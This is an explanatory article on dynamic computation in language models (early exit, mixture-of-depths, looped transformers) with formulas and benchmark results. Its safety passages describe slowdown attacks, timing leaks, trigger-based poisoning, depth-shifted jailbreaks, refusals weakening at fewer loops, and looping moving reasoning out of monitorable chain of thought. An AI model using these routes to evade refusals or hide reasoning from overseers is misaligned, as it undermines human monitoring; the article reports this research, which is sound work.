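# Dynamic computation in neural networks: early exit, mixture-of-depths, looped transformers and their safety

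## What it means for a network to vary its own computation

A dynamic neural network can vary the amount or path of its computation between inputs, between parts of the same input, or between runs. Most networks are static. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a static model as one whose operations and weights stay fixed once training ends. Such a model uses as much computation to classify an easy photograph as a confusing one. Shallow networks get many easy inputs right, so people usually build dynamic networks to avoid running extra layers where they help little. The idea predates deep learning. Engineers used to connect several models in series or in parallel and run only some of them for each input.

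Language models that vary their computation usually vary depth, the number of layers a piece of text passes through before the model produces its next word. Such a model might skip a layer or run one twice.

### From text to the next token

Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the textbook account in *Speech and Language Processing*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the token's internal state, or hidden state, which had 512 numbers in the original transformer. The state then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. Small models have about 12 layers, the largest version of GPT-3 had 96, and some newer models have more.

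A layer has two working parts. One is attention, which moves information between tokens. Take the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A reader who has got only as far as "it" can't yet tell whether the word stands for the chicken or the road, and attention lets the state for "it" take in something from both. The layer multiplies each state by three weight matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

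$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in the key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Real layers make several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices. The other main part of the layer, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's state independently of the others.

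Both parts add their result to the state instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing *x* for the state that enters a layer and *h* for the state that leaves it:

$$t = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x),\qquad h = t + \mathrm{FeedForward}(t)$$

Dynamic networks lean heavily on those plus signs. A layer that doesn't run adds nothing, and the state travels on unchanged, still the right length for whichever layer comes next. For the same reason, a layer's output can go straight back in as its own input. (Whether anything sensible comes out is another matter, and usually takes extra training.)

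The output head, at the top of the stack, multiplies the final state of the last token by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

No token draws on later tokens, so the keys and values of the earlier text stay the same as the answer grows. Serving software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, rather than recomputing them for each new token. The cache holds separate entries for every application of a layer. When a model runs the same layer twice, the second pass starts from a different state and produces different keys and values. Reusing the weights therefore saves no cache memory, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.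 If a token stops early at layer 12, it has no keys and values at layer 20, where a later token may need them. Yoo (2026), in *ADEPT*, describes the cache for skipped layers as a bottleneck that limits the benefit of stopping early.

### Why an ordinary model spends the same depth on every token

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Nothing in the formulas above measures how hard the next token is to predict, so the model applies all 32 layers whether it is predicting the "of" in "in the middle of" or the last digit of a long sum. A 100-token answer takes 3,200 layer applications, whatever its subject. The computation per token does grow as the text gets longer, because the attention sum runs over more tokens, but this growth depends on the token's position in the text, not on its difficulty.

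### When to stop, what to run, how often to repeat

A dynamic design can change this in three ways. It can stop early. Under early exit, the model produces its output from an intermediate layer and skips everything above. If *F*<sup>1</sup>, *F*<sup>2</sup> and so on are the layers, Han and colleagues write the result for input *x<sub>i</sub>* as

$$y_i = F^{\ell_i}\circ F^{\ell_i-1}\circ\cdots\circ F^{1}(x_i),\qquad 1\le \ell_i\le L$$

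where *L* is the total number of layers and the stopping point *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* depends on the input. Suppose half the tokens in the 100-token answer stopped at layer 16. The count would fall from 3,200 layer applications to 2,400.

It can also choose which layers to run for which tokens. In layer skipping a token bypasses some layers and still goes through later ones. A gate *g* with the value 0 or 1 switches each layer's contribution off or on:

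$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + g^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\,F^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

In this formula, *F* is only what the layer adds to the state. Some designs determine separately for each token whether the layer processes it. Others give the layer a fixed capacity, say 50 tokens out of every 100, and a small learned component called a router picks which 50 it processes. The total amount of computation is then known in advance, and only its distribution over the tokens varies.

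Or the design can repeat a block. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. With *f* for the shared block, *x* for the input and *h<sub>k</sub>* for the internal state after *k* passes,

$$h_{k+1}=f(h_k,x)$$

The number of passes is the loop count. Running eight layers four times gives 32 layer applications but requires storing only eight layers of weights. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary 32-layer model with layers of the same size, so plain looping saves weight memory but not time. Repetition can also continue until the state stops changing, which is called a fixed point.

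A network can combine these decisions freely. A looped model still needs a rule for when to stop looping. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) presents a method that skips some of a model's layers and reuses others.

Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, resembles dynamic computation but works differently. In Raschka's example, a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 first writes 5 and 5, notes that their product is 25, and then gets to 3 and 7. The chain can be longer for a harder question, so total computation does vary, but each token still passes through the same 32 layers, and each step produces text that a person can read.

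That readable trail exists partly because of the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return from the top to the bottom only through the token the model has just produced. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that long step-by-step reasoning therefore has to pass through text. It defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Looping lengthens the chain without producing a token in between. A looped model can also write a chain of thought, so the two kinds of extra computation may well occur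 together.

The other design that resembles varying the amount of computation is mixture-of-experts, in which a layer contains several parallel sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. Han and colleagues class this as dynamic width, because every layer still runs and the router only chooses which experts to use within it. If the router always picks two experts out of eight, different tokens take different paths but use roughly the same amount of computation and pass through exactly the same number of layers. Older "soft" versions ran all the experts and weighted their outputs, so they saved no computation.

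### Who sets the amount

Something has to settle how deep the computation goes, and a good deal of the safety argument turns on what that is.

Often the operator, the company or person who serves the model, decides how much computation it uses, regardless of the user's prompt. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) uses exits that an operator selects to fit a computing budget. Raschka describes a looped model that the operator might run with 8, 32 or 64 loops.

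In other systems, an exit rule sets the amount of computation as the model runs. The rule may be fixed, such as stopping once two successive loops give nearly the same prediction, or learned, as with the halting gates that *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines. Either way, the amount of computation depends on the input, so whoever writes the input has some influence over it.

Real systems mix these. A learned gate usually has a stopping threshold that the operator can adjust, so the final depth depends on the training, the operator's setting and the prompt. A model described as adaptive can still use the same amount of compute for every token. Raschka notes that the public code for one looped model with a learned exit gate seems to compute every pass and only then select which one supplies the output. Some designers fix the loop count when they build the model, so neither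 the prompt nor the operator can change it.

An outsider who can only send prompts cannot change a loop count that the operator has fixed, though a prompt can still provoke a very long answer. If the model uses an exit rule that depends on the input, the outsider can try to influence when it exits through the prompt. The operator can also do damage with no outsider involved. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) consider a serving system that lowers the loop count to save money, then checks the result for quality without rechecking it for safety. They assume no attacker who can alter the weights.

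### Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Refusal training then teaches it to turn down dangerous requests. Developers generally build this training from demonstrations and preferences, the two ingredients of alignment training summarised in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Demonstrations are sample responses for the model to imitate, which in refusal training are refusals of harmful requests. Preferences are pairs of responses to the same request with the better one marked, and training makes the better one more likely. Azizi and colleagues observe that the looped models they study receive this training at a single depth.

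Counting refusals alone is a poor test of the result, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Azizi and colleagues therefore use the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. They also report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive real help.

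A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it has learned to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as an elaborate pretext. Others are odd-looking strings that a search program finds by replacing tokens and keeping the replacements that make compliance more likely. Researchers score both by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response judged harmful.

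Inputs built by search are a type of adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on integrity, which aim to cause a wrong output, from attacks on availability, which aim to make a system slow, costly or unusable. An attack on availability can leave the answer correct, so a monitor that checks only answers may miss it.

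### How someone could misuse variable computation

The most obvious way to misuse a dynamic network is to make it compute more than it normally would. A slowdown attack does this with a specially built input, which takes away the savings that justified the design. Gu and colleagues stress that one request of ordinary size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation, so filters that count requests or measure their length will let it through.

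Variable computation can also leak information. If response time depends on the input, anyone who measures it learns something about the model's internal computation. Gu and colleagues treat this timing channel separately from slowdowns because an eavesdropper doesn't need to make the model do extra work.

An attacker with access to the training data could poison it so that a network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then uses its full computation. Tampering with the stored weights could have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues regard these attacks on running time as other ways to reach the same computationally heavy steps that a hostile prompt would exploit.

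Weakened refusals are a different problem because they can arise by accident. When Azizi and colleagues halved the loop count of one small model, it kept most of its accuracy at school mathematics but gave real help with harmful requests about five times as often. Shallow computation may not always be riskier, though. Najmuldeen and Mousavi found early exits harder to jailbreak than the full model, by a wide margin in one model and a narrow one in the other. These results don't contradict each other, because Najmuldeen and Mousavi studied deliberate attacks on a different design, while Azizi and colleagues mostly used plain harmful requests.

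A model that can answer from several depths also gives an attacker several targets. Someone could tune a jailbreak against one depth and use it at another, so Wang and colleagues distinguish the source depth, where the attacker builds the prompt, from the inference depth, where the model answers it. A safety test at a single depth would miss failures at the others.

The remaining worry is that reasoning may move out of readable text. Developers read chains of thought, often with automated help, to catch models taking unauthorised actions, but looping allows more computation between readable tokens. The issue reached the general press in September 2026, when *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but points out that OpenAI has not confirmed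 it. The company's chief scientist has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this could equally describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

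## Early exit: stopping at an intermediate layer

An early-exit model checks at one or more intermediate layers whether it can skip the remaining layers for a token. After layer 8, for example, an output head turns the token's state into a prediction, and the model computes a confidence score. If the score meets a threshold, the model outputs the most probable token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the state continues to the next exit. The last layer has no test because there are no layers left to skip.

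Writing *h* for the state of token *t* after layer *i*, *W* for the output head at that layer, *c* for the confidence score and *λ* for the threshold, the rule is to stop at the first layer where

$$c^{\,i}_t \ge \lambda,\qquad\text{and output}\qquad y_{t+1}=\arg\max\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_i\,h^{\,i}_t)$$

With a higher confidence threshold, more tokens go through every layer. "Confidence" here is a number computed from the network's internal values, and it need not match the probability that the predicted token is correct.

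Take a model with 24 layers and exits after layers 8 and 16. Suppose 60% of tokens stop at layer 8, 25% stop at layer 16 and the other 15% go all the way. The average depth is

$$0.60\times 8+0.25\times 16+0.15\times 24=12.4\ \text{layers}$$

or 52% of the full cost. If running time followed the layer count exactly, the model would write 1.9 times as fast. (It doesn't, for reasons that come later in this section.)

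An ordinary model is badly suited to early exit because its output head was trained only on final states. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the head of Llama 1 7B after each of its 32 layers while the model completed a short program. The lowest layers gave irrelevant predictions. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The "for" that opens a loop needed all 32 layers, though it looks trivial to a programmer. The token "range" was the top prediction at layer 7, lost that place somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

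Designers can therefore make intermediate states readable by adding a small trained converter between the layer and the head, or by training the network itself to predict from many depths. The converter in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) is a single square matrix plus an offset. *FlexEE* (2026) trains Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict from many depths and reports much better predictions from the intermediate layers, with the final layer nearly unchanged.

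### The early classifiers

Early exit in deep networks started with image recognition. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added side branches to three existing networks, each branch ending in its own classifier. A branch stopped the computation when the entropy of its prediction, −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible labels, fell below a threshold. Entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one label. In a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of images exited at the first branch, and the network ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer network for photographs ran 1.9 times as fast and lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

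Adding an intermediate classifier can also make a network's final output less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found a drop of up to 7% when they added a single one to a standard image network. They suspected that the early layers had learned features useful to the intermediate classifier and lost information that the later layers needed. Their network, MSDNet, connects each layer directly to all later ones, so later layers can recover information that an intermediate layer has dropped. It also computes coarse features of the whole image from the first layer on.

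In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) replaced confidence scores with a rule called PABEE, because a single classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high. PABEE counts how many layers in a row have left the prediction unchanged, and stops when the count reaches a preset "patience". With a patience of six, the language model ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1.

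All these networks give one answer per input. A model that generates text needs a new exit decision at every token, and each decision affects the later ones.

### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents CALM, a method for exiting early under those conditions. It uses T5, a model with an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer. Only the decoder exits early, and it has just eight layers in the main experiments. All of the decoder's layers are trained to predict the next token, with more weight on the higher ones.

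CALM can measure confidence in three ways. The softmax response is the gap between the two highest token probabilities, so 0.70 for "mat" and 0.10 for "rug" give a score of 0.60. Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer:

$$c^{\,i}_t=\frac{h^{\,i}_t\cdot h^{\,i-1}_t}{\lVert h^{\,i}_t\rVert\,\lVert h^{\,i-1}_t\rVert}$$

A model can decide when to exit using the cosine similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers, which approaches 1 when a layer barely changes the state's direction. This requires no extra trained parts. Another option is a small linear classifier that predicts whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's. The developers train this classifier last, with the rest of the model frozen.

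The softmax response gave the largest cut in layers overall, but it requires a lot of computation because the model must score its whole vocabulary at each layer. In one news-summarisation setting, the decoder used 1.73 layers per token but did about twice its normal amount of arithmetic. It still ran faster because the next layer can start before the scoring finishes. The classifier requires very little computation and occasionally gave the better speedup despite using more layers. Saturation often did worse than giving every token the same reduced depth.

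CALM also has to fill the gap that an early exit leaves in the KV cache. If a token exits at layer 2, CALM copies its hidden state from that layer to every skipped layer and applies each layer's own key and value matrices to it. This takes much less computation than running the layers, and CALM can do it for all of them at once because they share the same input.

To measure the damage from copying, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle, an idealised exit rule that has access to the full model's prediction and stops at the first layer whose prediction matches it. Any difference in the finished text must then come from the copied states. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model, and used an average of 1.53 layers per token. The score fell to 23.02 when they copied the keys and values instead of the state.

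### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator cares about the quality of whole answers, while the threshold acts on single tokens. CALM connects the two with a set of sample prompts. The operator picks a tolerance *δ* between 0 and 1 and one of two comparisons. Textual consistency limits how far the early-exit text may differ from the full model's text. Risk consistency needs reference answers, and limits how much worse the early-exit text may score against them. For textual consistency, with *D* as the measure of difference, the requirement is

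$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}},Y_{\text{full}})\big]\le\delta\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

where *ε*, the accepted chance of ending up with a bad threshold, was 5% in the experiments.

The search starts with a very strict threshold and works downward. At each step the software runs all *n* sample prompts, measures the average difference *Ê*, and calculates

$$p=e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E))^2}$$

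This is an upper limit on the chance of measuring so small a difference if the threshold really broke the tolerance. If *p* is no more than *ε*, the threshold passes and the software tries the next one down. The first failure ends the search, and the model keeps the last threshold that passed, or runs at full depth if none did. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, for instance, a measured difference of 0.05 gives *p* = 0.007 and passes. A difference of 0.07 gives 0.17 and fails, although it lies within the tolerance, because 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out bad luck. (The actual experiments used a somewhat sharper formula.)

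The guarantee covers an average, so a particular answer may differ from the full model's by much more than *δ*. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the sample prompts, an assumption that hostile prompts violate. It does not limit running time, which slowdown attacks try to increase.

A wrong token near the start has more text after it to spoil. CALM can allow for this with a threshold that relaxes as the answer grows:

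$$\lambda'_t=0.9\,\lambda+0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here *N* is the maximum length and *τ* controls how fast the threshold falls. With *λ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 4 (the *τ* used for summaries), it falls from 0.55 to about 0.45.

With the softmax response and a textual tolerance of 0.1, the estimated speedup for the whole model was 1.41 times on summaries, 2.01 on translation and 1.63 on question answering. Loosening the tolerance to 0.25 raised these to 2.57, 2.83 and 1.88. Question answering gained least from the looser setting because its answers are only about five tokens long, so the encoder takes up much of the running time. The highest speedup, 3.53 times, was on summaries under risk consistency.

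### LayerSkip: draft with the early layers, check with the rest

CALM accepts some change in the text in return for speed. LayerSkip can avoid that trade, by using early exits only as drafts. It starts with two changes to training. The first is layer dropout, which skips layers at random so that the network comes to rely less on the upper ones. With layers numbered from 0 to *L* − 1, layer *l* drops out with probability

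$$p_l=p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)}-1\right)$$

which is zero for the bottom layer and *p*<sub>max</sub> for the top one. When Elhoushi and colleagues retrained the 32-layer Llama 2 7B they set the maximum to 10%, so a layer halfway up dropped out about 4% of the time.

The other change is a loss that scores predictions from many depths through one shared output head *g*:

$$J=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} e_l\;\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x_{l+1}),Y\big),\qquad \sum_l e_l=1$$

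CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct next token *Y* a low probability, and the weights *e<sub>l</sub>* increase with depth. Scoring every layer at every step slows training and worsens the final layer's predictions, so the developers activate only some exits at each step, for instance by rotating through them.

In Llama 2 7B, this reduced perplexity at the middle layer from 1,900 to 8.1 on Wikipedia text, while the final layer stayed at 4.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The middle layer still did poorly on open-ended answers. On a test of factual questions, the retrained model got 4% right from its middle layer, while the original got 25% right at full depth. Accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice tests, probably because they need only one token, while an error in a longer answer can affect everything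 after it.

Self-speculative decoding corrects these errors. Suppose the first eight layers draft "sat on the chair". The software sends all four positions through the remaining 24 layers in a single pass to get the full model's choice at each one. If those choices are "sat on the mat", the software keeps "sat on the", replaces "chair" with "mat" and starts a new draft from there. The lower layers don't run again for the kept tokens, because their results are in the cache.

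If the model always picks its most probable token, each token it keeps is the one the full model would have chosen after the same text. The whole output therefore matches the full model's, though tiny rounding differences can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Plain early exit doesn't check tokens against the full model, so a wrong token stays in the text, and later tokens build on it and on the approximate cache entries for the skipped layers.

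The effect shows clearly in a 24-layer model that Elhoushi and colleagues trained to convert requests into structured commands:

| Exit or draft layer | Accuracy, plain early exit | Accuracy, with verification | Speedup with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 83.3% | 82.9% | 1.24× |
| 12 | 79.4% | 82.9% | 1.64× |
| 6 | 62.9% | 82.9% | 2.0× |

Exiting at an earlier layer makes plain early exit much less accurate, but with verification it affects only the speed. Plain early exit can therefore expose users to behaviour changes caused by reduced depth, which exact verification prevents. However, verification reproduces the full-depth output of the model retrained with LayerSkip, which may already be worse than the original. After this retraining, Llama 3 8B fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on a broad knowledge test.

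Speedups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times across models and tasks. On news summaries, exiting at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B without verification produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the ordinary model, but the ROUGE-2 score, another overlap measure, fell from 0.079 to 0.012. With verification, the score was 0.078 and the speedup was 1.86 times.

None of this saves arithmetic, because every drafted token eventually goes through all the layers, even if it is later discarded. The gain comes from reading the model's weights from memory less often. A processor generating one token at a time spends most of its time on these reads, and a single read can serve several tokens. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, measured this effect on Llama 2 70B, where a step for 47 requests took only 1.10 times as long as a step for 16.

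### Why batching wipes out much of the saving

That same property makes early exit less effective on a busy server, which normally generates a token for many requests at once. Suppose eight requests share a step in the 24-layer example, each stopping independently, and the step must run as many layers as its deepest token needs. The chance that all eight stop at layer 8 is 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or less than 2%, and the chance that at least one needs all 24 layers is 73%. The average step therefore runs 21.7 layers, which is 90% of full depth instead of 52%. With 32 requests, almost every step runs all 24 layers. Teerapittayanon and colleagues noted that larger batches reduce the benefit. They measured their speedups on one image at a time, and Zhou and colleagues measured theirs on one text at a time.

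Tokens that stop early can sit out the upper layers, but the processor must still read those layers' weights for the tokens that continue. Liu and colleagues tested this on one processor with simulated exits. Even the most favourable pattern, in which 90% of tokens stopped a quarter of the way up Llama 2 70B, raised throughput by at most 7%. (The gain was larger where weight reading took up less of each step.)

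Forcing all requests in a batch to exit together can ruin the output. When a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B ran each request alone, about half the tokens exited early, and the model solved 21.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. In batches of 64 where tokens could exit only if all the requests agreed, fewer than 1% exited early. When a majority was enough, accuracy dropped to 3.2%, because some tokens exited without having met their own threshold. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, also warns that per-token exits can lower a server's total throughput, and proposes sharing weights between layers as part of the remedy.

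DREX, a serving system built by Liu and colleagues, holds unfinished tokens at the exit layer over several steps, then runs them through the upper layers together in one pass. This kept accuracy at 20.8%, close to that of requests running alone, and more than doubled throughput on the simulated 70B exits. On real summaries from LayerSkip models, the speedup was 1.58 to 1.91 times. However, the text arrives less evenly because some tokens have to wait for the next full pass.

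### The cost of the missing cache entries

The gaps in the KV cache reduce the saving even when a request runs alone. In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) estimated that Llama 3.2 1B with trained exit layers could solve mathematics problems 3.3 times as fast, with a 6% loss of accuracy, if filling the gaps and making the exit decisions took no time. They then timed the existing ways of handling the gaps. Recomputing the missing entries when a later token needs them means doing much of the skipped work after all. Hiding the affected tokens from attention lowers quality, so the model has to run deeper to compensate. CALM's copying is a compromise between speed and accuracy.

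A rule that each token in a response must stop at the same layer as the previous token or an earlier one was faster than any of these. No token needs a layer that an earlier token skipped, but a hard token late in the response can't use more layers than the token before it, even if it needs them.

River-LLM still sends an exiting token through the remaining layers, but uses compressed copies with 4-bit weights, which need less computation and fill the cache with close approximations. The measured speedup was 1.53 to 2.16 times. *N-vium* (2026) instead postpones the upper layers and runs them later together with future tokens. This recovers the cache exactly, but the model must be trained from scratch.

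### Early exit in current language models

In April 2026, Shen and Zou described early exit for language models as "largely confined to the academic domain so far". Serving costs are part of the reason, but recent models also seem to have fewer layers that can be skipped. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied each model's ordinary output head to its intermediate states. They used an oracle that exits when the resulting scores are similar enough to the final layer's, and measured the largest share of layers it could skip while losing no more than about five points of accuracy. On a broad knowledge test, the oracle could skip 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, 0.3% in Llama 4 Scout and none in Qwen2 7B.

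Longer training is a plausible cause. Wei and colleagues followed one open model through its training and saw its middle layers become less like the final one. Elhoushi and colleagues had found that middle-layer perplexity rose as they trained on more text, unless they added the early-exit loss. Instruction tuning seems to delay agreement with the final layer further.

One exception to the trend is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which allowed the most skipping, at 7.3%, despite being one of the newer models in the comparison. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, a type that Wei and colleagues generally found less suitable than dense transformers. They consider dense models above 20 billion parameters the best remaining candidates.

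These tiny percentages don't contradict the 3.3-fold estimate for Llama 3.2 1B, which relied on trained exit layers, because Wei and colleagues deliberately studied models without any. Their results show that developers can't expect early exit to work on a recent model without extra training, but they are much weaker evidence about models trained for it. *FlexEE* suggests that such training still improves the middle layers of Llama 3.

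Early exit competes with other ways of speeding up generation, such as EAGLE, which adds a small drafting component to a model and has the full model check every draft. On news summaries with as many requests as memory allowed, Liu and colleagues got speedups with early exit that were 9% to 63% larger than EAGLE's. EAGLE was faster with only 16 requests, and also on passages from books with the two larger models. They mainly blamed current early-exit models, none of which could exit often enough for the largest gains without a serious loss of quality.

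## Mixture-of-depths: choosing which tokens a layer processes

An early-exit model can skip only the last layers, so a token that exits at layer 8 misses layer 20 even if that layer would have corrected the prediction. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), a token can skip one layer and still go through the next. The designer decides in advance how many tokens a layer will process, and the model learns which ones.

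### How the router chooses

The router in this design is a single vector of weights, *w*. Multiplying it by a token's internal state gives one number, the token's score:

$$r_i = w^{\top}x_i$$

The layer ranks the scores of all the tokens in the text and takes the top *k*, where *k* is its capacity. If *P* is the cutoff between the top *k* and the rest, the state that leaves the layer is

$$x_i^{\ell+1}=\begin{cases} r_i\,f_i(\tilde X)+x_i & \text{if } r_i>P\\[2pt] x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

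Here *f* is what attention and the feed-forward network add to the state, and *X̃* contains only the selected tokens, which attend only to one another in this layer. A token that bypasses the layer leaves no keys or values there, so later tokens can't attend to it in that layer. CALM has to fill similar gaps after an early exit, because its model needs keys and values from every earlier token at each layer. A mixture-of-depths model is trained with the gaps from the start, and Raposo and colleagues expect the gaps to shrink the KV cache.

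The factor *r<sub>i</sub>* in front of *f* looks unnecessary, since the ranking already settles which tokens go in. It is there for training. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, and a tiny change in *w* almost never alters which tokens make the top *k*. The selection alone would therefore give the router a gradient of zero. Multiplying by the score makes the output change smoothly with *w*. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for token *i*, the chain rule gives

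$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial r_i}=g_i\cdot f_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}(g_i\cdot f_i)\,x_i$$

When a larger contribution from the layer would reduce the loss, *g<sub>i</sub>* · *f<sub>i</sub>* is negative and training raises the token's score, so the layer becomes more likely to select similar tokens. Training lowers the score when a larger contribution would increase the loss. Tokens that bypass the layer add nothing to the sum. Raposo and colleagues tried including the scores of these tokens too and found this unnecessary.

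### What a capacity of 12.5% saves

If a text has 2,048 tokens and the layer's capacity is 12.5%, the layer processes 256 tokens and the other 1,792 skip it. The feed-forward network and the matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values process each token separately, so their computation falls to 1/8. The number of token pairs that attention compares falls further, from 2,048² (about 4.2 million) to 256² (65,536), which is 1/64.

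The whole model saves less than this, because the design worked best with a router on every other layer. Across one ordinary and one routed layer, feed-forward computation is 56% of normal and the number of attention comparisons is 51%. Raposo and colleagues tried capacities from 95% downwards, and results improved gradually as capacity fell to 12.5%, then got worse below that. Choosing the tokens at random did far worse than an ordinary transformer, so the gain depends on what the router learns.

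In *X-MoD*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why an intermediate capacity works best. For a given amount of compute per token, a lower capacity allows more layers, but attention in each routed layer covers less of the text. They found that the best capacity was lower for longer texts, where a small share still amounts to many tokens.

### A fixed total

With top-*k* selection, the layer processes 256 tokens for any text, and the input affects only which 256. This is the main practical difference from the exit rules of the previous section, under which a difficult text takes more compute than an easy one. Because the number is fixed, software can reserve the right amount of memory beforehand, and a hostile prompt can't make the layer process more tokens than its capacity.

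In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens processed by more layers tended to be those where the model was less certain about the next token. The score probably doesn't measure difficulty alone, because a token whose successor is easy to predict may still be worth processing if later tokens use its keys and values.

### The problem with future tokens

Suppose a layer processes the two highest-scoring tokens out of four, and the first two score 0.9 and 0.4. The layer processes the second token if the other two score 0.3 and 0.2, but not if they score 0.6 and 0.7. During training the layer can rank all four because the whole text is available, but during generation the later tokens don't exist yet. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds that a model trained this way learns to rely on information from future tokens, which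 it doesn't have during generation.

Raposo and colleagues tested two fixes. One adds a second loss to training, which treats the score as a guess about whether the token will make the top *k*. With *y<sub>i</sub>* = 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the others, and *σ* for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=-\sum_i\big[y_i\log\sigma(r_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i))\big]$$

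The extra loss pushes *σ(r<sub>i</sub>)* above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest. During generation, a token enters the layer if its value is above 0.5, which requires no knowledge of later tokens. It also made the model's predictions about 0.2% to 0.3% worse.

The other fix leaves the router unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict, from the same state, whether the token will make the top *k*. Training this network doesn't alter the main model, so the main model's predictions don't get worse. The small network was right more than 97% of the time soon after training began, though always answering "no" would be right 87.5% of the time. The stronger evidence is that switching from top-*k* to the predictor did little harm on 256,000 held-out sequences.

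Either fix weakens the guarantee about compute. When each token gets its own yes-or-no decision, the layer will process about one token in eight on ordinary text, but the rule doesn't enforce that share on unusual text. Serving software would have to impose a separate limit and make the layer skip any tokens beyond it.

The switch can also do more damage than Raposo and colleagues saw. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, studied mixture-of-experts models in which each expert picks its top *k* tokens. They trained with top-*k* and evaluated with a fixed cutoff. When the experts chose from pools of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation. With pools of 512,000 the two figures were almost equal, at 2.840 and 2.843, because the cutoff in a huge pool hardly depends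 on any one token. Their own method uses the same cutoff *c* in training and generation, and keeps it up to date with a running average:

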